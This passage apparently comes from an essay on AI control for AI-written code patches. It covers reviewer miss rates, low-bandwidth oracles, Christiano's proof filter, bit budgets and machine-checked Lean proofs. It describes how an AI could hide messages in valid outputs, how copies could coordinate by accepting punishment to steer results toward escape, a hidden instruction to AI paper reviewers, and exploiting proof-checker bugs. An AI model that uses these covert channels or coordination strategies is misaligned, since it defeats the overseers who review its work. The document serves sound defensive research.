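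Planting one test patch a week among the daily patches would give 52 tests a year. A reviewer who caught all of the first 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Someone other than the AI would have to write the test patches, and the company would have to keep any that were approved out of the product.

Motivating people has worked less well. Kunar and colleagues falsely told people that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. Those people then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Emphasizing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find letters but not cancers.

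#### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 13.6% of bad items and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them catches

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%

Beating the classifier's 89% would take 16 such reviewers, each with a veto. If each also independently rejected 3% of good items, the group would reject 39% of those items.

Real mistakes are only partly independent. For *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) showed the same people each display twice. If misses were pure chance, missing a target once would not change the odds of missing it again. If the display determined them, people would miss the same targets both times. The results lay 20–30% of the way from the first case to the second. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found that when a display held two different targets, people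 missed the same one on both showings almost twice as often as chance predicts.

Evidence on whether a second reviewer helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it didn't. In the second study, according to Chen and Howe, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Two colleagues who review the same AI's patches every day are likely to share habits and blind spots.

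A machine that makes different mistakes from a human reviewer can catch much of what the reviewer misses, but the reviewer may then add very little. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, instead of 6.

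## Designs that leave the AI less freedom: short answer lists, unique answers and machine checks

Even a reviewer who caught every faulty patch would let the AI choose among 2^1,000 working versions. A company can narrow that choice by limiting what the AI may submit. Tighter limits leave less room for hidden messages and misleading arguments, but they also rule out more kinds of work.

### Choosing from a short list

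Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about an AI that answers questions. They assume it is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping the computer that holds it, and knows at least one answer that would get it released, perhaps by tricking the reader. They also assume it will give that answer if it can. Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list that people have vetted to exclude such answers. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

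The list has to be short enough for people to check every item, as with the inputs to Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer. For general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, or how many bits from an AI a person can safely read.

The AI's reward for each answer also has to be independent of anything that happens after that question ends. An AI that cared about later events could give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. A company that rewarded its AI for a year of smooth running would break this rule. Even a company that followed the rule couldn't be sure training had produced an AI that cares only about the current answer.

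Two AIs can cause the same problem. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They ask one AI for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each AI picks from 32 safe answers, but together they can produce any of 1,024 messages that nobody has vetted. If one of those messages would get both AIs released, each AI can supply half of it.

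As a remedy, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying each half before asking for the next. Once people have checked the first AI's answer, they reward that AI and shut it down, so it gains nothing from what the second one does. A search for a bug can often work this way. One AI names one of 32 parts of a program, a programmer tests that part alone to confirm the fault is there, and another AI narrows the search to one of 32 sections within it. The method fails for a 10-bit code that opens a lock, because people can't test the first half of the code separately.

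Giving an answer can also make it true. In one of the paper's experiments, a fictional company's profit is 70% of what it would have earned without a prediction, plus 60% of whatever the AI publicly predicts. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earns 7.8 if the AI predicts 6, so that prediction is wrong. If the AI predicts 10.5, the company earns exactly 10.5.

An AI can have a free choice even on a short list if its answer affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose it is asked which stock will rise most next week. Without a recommendation, stock A would rise 5% and stock B 4%, but the AI's recommendation adds 3 percentage points to whichever it names. Either answer would then be correct, so the AI can pick the one that suits it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions where giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

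A reader of *Contest*, a 2019 post by Armstrong that offered prizes for good questions to ask such an AI, gave a related warning. If a dangerous AI were about to appear and one option on the list would stop it, the oracle might recommend a different option, expecting a generous reward from the dangerous AI. The choice could be disastrous even if every option on the list were harmless in itself.

The design suits decisions among options that people have already written down. Armstrong's example is a funder with a million possible AI safety projects. The AI picks one project and the funder picks another at random. A year later, the AI gets its reward if the funder judges that the AI's project did better. The funder doesn't need to define success in advance. But choosing among a million projects takes 20 bits of information, and nobody is likely to have vetted them all.

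For the daily patches, an AI of this kind could pick which of 32 known faults explains an error, or which of several human-written patches to install, but it couldn't write a new patch.

### Pinning down a single answer

Operators can't include an undiscovered mathematical proof in a list of allowed answers. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) described a way to get such a proof from a hostile AI without letting it choose what the proof looks like. The scheme assumes that the AI cares above all about whether its operators press a reward button or a punishment button.

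Letting the AI hand over a valid proof directly would be risky, because its wording could contain a threat or a trick. So the AI gives its proof to a filter, a simple program that checks it and reports only whether it is valid. The filter accepts proofs for ten minutes and always reports when the time is up, which keeps the AI from signaling through the timing. The operators press the reward button after a yes and the punishment button after a no. They then destroy the AI and start a new one for the next question.

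Suppose a theorem's only valid proofs of up to four bits are 0110, 0111 and 1100. Real proofs are far longer, but the method is the same.

| Can you give the filter a valid proof that … | Report |
|---|---|
| is 1 bit long? | No |
| is 2 bits long? | No |
| is 3 bits long? | No |
| is 4 bits long? | Yes |
| is 4 bits long and begins with 0? | Yes |
| … begins with 00? | No, so it begins with 01 |
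| … begins with 010? | No, so it begins with 011 |
| … is 0110? | Yes |

After eight questions, two per bit, the operators have 0110, the shortest proof and the first in numerical order among proofs of that length. An AI can't get a "yes" without a valid proof, so it can deceive the operators only by withholding a proof it has found, which brings the punishment.

At ten minutes per question, a 1,000-bit proof takes two weeks and a trillion-bit proof about 38 million years. Christiano also outlined a faster version that needs only about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours, for a trillion bits. About 40 of the questions are used to find the proof's length by repeated halving, since 2^40 is about a trillion. The other 40 are used to find how many random conditions to add. About half of all possible proofs meet any one condition, so ten conditions would reduce 1,024 valid proofs to about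 one. The filter lets the whole text through when only one proof that the AI can find will pass. The result is a random valid proof instead of the first in order.

#### Why the scheme fails

The argument fails if the separate AIs can coordinate. In the example, suppose the AI asked for a proof beginning with 0 withholds it. The remaining questions then lead to 1100. A single AI has changed the result by accepting punishment, perhaps because 1100 contains a message that will help a later AI escape.

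With enough refusals, the AIs could steer the questions toward any valid proof, and so send as much hidden information as one AI that wrote the proof directly. The operators would struggle to notice, because the obvious way to show that no earlier proof exists is to try every candidate. One commenter thought this would be completely impractical with more than about 2^70 candidates.

Christiano first replied that no AI would make the sacrifice, because nothing a later AI could do for it would outweigh the punishment. Commenters disagreed, arguing that AIs that reason alike might settle on the same plan without communicating, and that each might expect a share of what an escaped AI could gain. An escaped AI might also find a way to undo the punishment. Christiano had no proof that a rational AI wouldn't act this way, and he later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work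 at all".

The one-bit reports therefore protected the operators only if each AI cared about nothing but its own reward. If people could guarantee that motive, the scheme would suit any problem where a program can check every requirement, such as finding a proof, a school timetable, or a physical theory that fits a lot of data.

Asking for the shortest program that passes a set of tests would still be a poor way to write software, because that program is likely to leave out whatever the tests don't check, including protection against attackers. Christiano mentions a similar danger with cures for cancer. If almost all of them would also wipe out humanity, removing the AI's influence over the choice of cure wouldn't help.

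### Giving the AI a budget of bits

Safeguarded AI, a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple, requires a proof with each AI output. Dalrymple has sketched several ways to limit hidden information, ranging from allowing the AI no choice to allowing it a measured amount.

In the strictest case, the AI proves that its answer is the only one that meets the specification, as with the total of a year's invoices. The AI then has no choice between acceptable answers to exploit. Unlike in Christiano's scheme, this holds whatever the AI's goals are and however many copies cooperate.

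Some answers differ only in form, and a program can convert these to a single standard version. For example, ten independent steps can go in 3,628,800 orders, which is enough to carry 21.8 bits of information. Sorting the steps alphabetically removes all 21.8 bits. Using a program is safer than asking a second AI to paraphrase, because a programmer can work out exactly which versions become identical.

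For the daily patches, a program could rename every variable by a fixed rule, sort the independent steps and delete the comments before the reviewer sees the code. The reviewer would then approve or reject this standard version, which would be harder to understand without helpful names or comments. As with paraphrasing code, the program would also have to know which steps it can safely reorder.

Where conversion is too hard, the answer could stay inside a sealed system that only responds to questions about it. Suppose a delivery company's AI has found two routes of 12 kilometers each and chosen one. The question "How long is the route?" gets the same response for either route. The response to "Does it start with a left turn?" may depend on which route the AI chose, so it could carry one bit of information from the AI. Dalrymple would require users to prove that the response to a question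 doesn't depend on the AI's choice before the system responds. The company could use this system to quote delivery prices based on distance, but not to give drivers directions, since those differ between the routes.

#### Two bits a day

Most practical problems have many acceptable answers that lead to different behavior. Dalrymple next suggests proving an upper limit on how many distinct behaviors the specification allows. If it allows *M* behaviors, the AI's choice carries at most log₂ *M* bits. He thought perhaps 2 bits a day would be acceptable for an AI whose output goes to people, insecure computer systems or machines that make DNA.

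At two bits a day, an AI can choose among four behaviors each day and send 730 bits a year. An AI that knew a 256-bit key would need 128 days to send it. If the company replaced the key every 30 days, the AI could send at most 60 bits of each key before it expired. But this limit wouldn't protect a secret that is one or two bits long, and the AI could still send a signal to act.

To keep the daily patches within this budget, the company would need a specification that at most four programs could satisfy after conversion to a standard form that removes differences in names and ordering. Such a specification would settle almost every decision a programmer normally makes. The budget is easier to meet when the AI controls something with few settings, such as which of four charging schedules a warehouse's batteries follow each day.

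#### Leaving the choice to chance

When the number of acceptable behaviors is too large, Dalrymple proposes choosing among them with random numbers from a certified source. If 1,024 behaviors are acceptable, an AI that picked one itself could send 10 bits, but a random pick in which each is equally likely carries no message from the AI.

The AI might still bias the draw. If it can raise the chance of either half of the behaviors from 50% to 75%, each result can carry up to 0.19 bits of information. Dalrymple hoped to bound the bias by the relative entropy between the AI's way of choosing and an average over all correct behaviors, but said he hadn't worked out all the details. Cachin used the same measure for detecting hidden messages in letters.

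According to one reply to Dalrymple, removing the bias completely would take too much computing, but a realistic system might keep the leak below about one bit per sentence. A document of 1,000 sentences could then leak up to 1,000 bits, which is 500 days' allowance at 2 bits a day. The guarantee would stop an AI from smuggling out a gigabyte, but not an encryption key.

The one-bit figure is a guess, and the formula in the same reply suggests a better result. In that formula, computing time usually grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted leak. Reducing the leak from half a bit per sentence to a thousandth of a bit would then take only ten times as much computing, and 1,000 sentences would leak about 1 bit in total. Neither figure comes from a working system. Until someone builds one, a budget of a few bits a day is more realistic for short decisions than for long documents or programs.

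### Letting a machine check the proof

Christiano's filter needed a program that could recognize a valid proof, and his example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians rushed to check the proof by computer.

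A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof and accepts or rejects the whole proof. Its verdict is one bit, like a human reviewer's, but it applies fixed rules of logic, so persuasive writing and hidden instructions have no effect on it. Other automated reviewers lack this protection. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports on a paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in one of its figures. The instruction, in tiny text the same color as the graph, was to give a "balanced but ultimately good review".

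Machines can also check proofs that are far too long for people to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and a person reading one line per second without stopping would need five months to finish it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to examine the proof reports that the check ran out of memory on an ordinary machine but succeeded on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

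#### What the verdict covers

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that when humans oversee more capable AI, a machine should check the proof and a person should check only that the formal statement matches what people meant.

A formal statement can still differ from the intended theorem. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Someone would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

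A statement can also depend on too many definitions to check at a glance. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of these groups. A reviewer who has to read thousands of lines of AI-generated code faces some of the same problems as one who reads an AI's patches.

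Sometimes the formal statement covers less than the paper that comes with it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's post, among 290 theorems with such code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered every main result.

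A similar gap appears in OpenAI's December work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, under which a certain kind of space must be an ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. That check doesn't establish the further claim, made in the six accompanying papers, that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

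OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena, none of the three came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence for formal checks, because about 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code, and a single error placed at random would probably have fallen in one of them. The stronger reason to trust a formal proof is that the kernel checks every step, including the signs.

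A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written version is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and finds that they don't correspond. The Lean version still proves the theorem, but it gives no assurance that the written argument is correct. The paper also shows that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. The same problem arises in software if an AI proves something about a simplified description of a patch and the company then releases the patch itself.

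#### When the checker has a bug

Proof checkers can have bugs, although one participant in the 2010 discussion of Christiano's scheme wrote that bug-free ones already existed. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it relied on a bug in the kernel of Lean, a proof checker. Another researcher used the bug to prove a plain contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the contradiction was reported.

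The false proof also got past a slightly outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Someone who knows both bugs can build a proof that exploits both, so even if each checker had only a 1% chance of an exploitable bug, the chance of a false proof passing both could be higher than 1 in 10,000. A third checker had the same bug as the official kernel, because its developers had copied that part of the design.

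Lean now comes with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also wrote a proof, checked by the official kernel, that con-leche's method can never accept a contradiction as long as standard set theory has none. Bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate it into a second programming language and proved that the translation follows the same method. The same bug is very unlikely to affect both languages.

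These precautions matter because an AI under pressure to produce a proof might look for a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked.

#### What a valid proof can still carry

A correct proof can contain a hidden message, because most theorems have many proofs. If an AI had just one free yes-or-no choice in every 100 lines, a proof of 13 million lines could carry 130,000 bits. Running several checkers doesn't reduce the number of bits the proof can carry.

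People who only need to know whether a theorem is true can delete the proof unread and keep the checker's verdict. This is Christiano's filter with a single question, and it releases at most one bit. Mathematicians would lose the explanation, which is often what they value most in a proof. Whoever runs the check also needs to isolate the computer, because the AI's code runs on it. Xena's author did this with the Fermat proof, since unknown code could in theory delete every file on the machine. Lean's new checking command isolates the process by default.

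A company can't keep a patch private in the same way, but it can require a proof with every patch. If the proof has to show that the new code never reads the signing key and never contacts an address outside an approved list, a patch that emails the key to a stranger would fail even if a bribed reviewer approved it. The company could delete the proof after checking it, but the patch would still have its 1,000 bits of freedom, so the company would also need to put the patch into a standard form.

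If the AI writes the list of forbidden actions, the reviewer has another long document to check, and if people write it, the list can be short but covers only the dangers they thought of. Con-leche shows that an AI can write useful software together with a proof that it meets a requirement, when that requirement is as precise as never accepting a contradiction. Nobody has a formal statement of "customers will find the new payment page easier to use", so a person would still have to judge a patch meant to achieve that.
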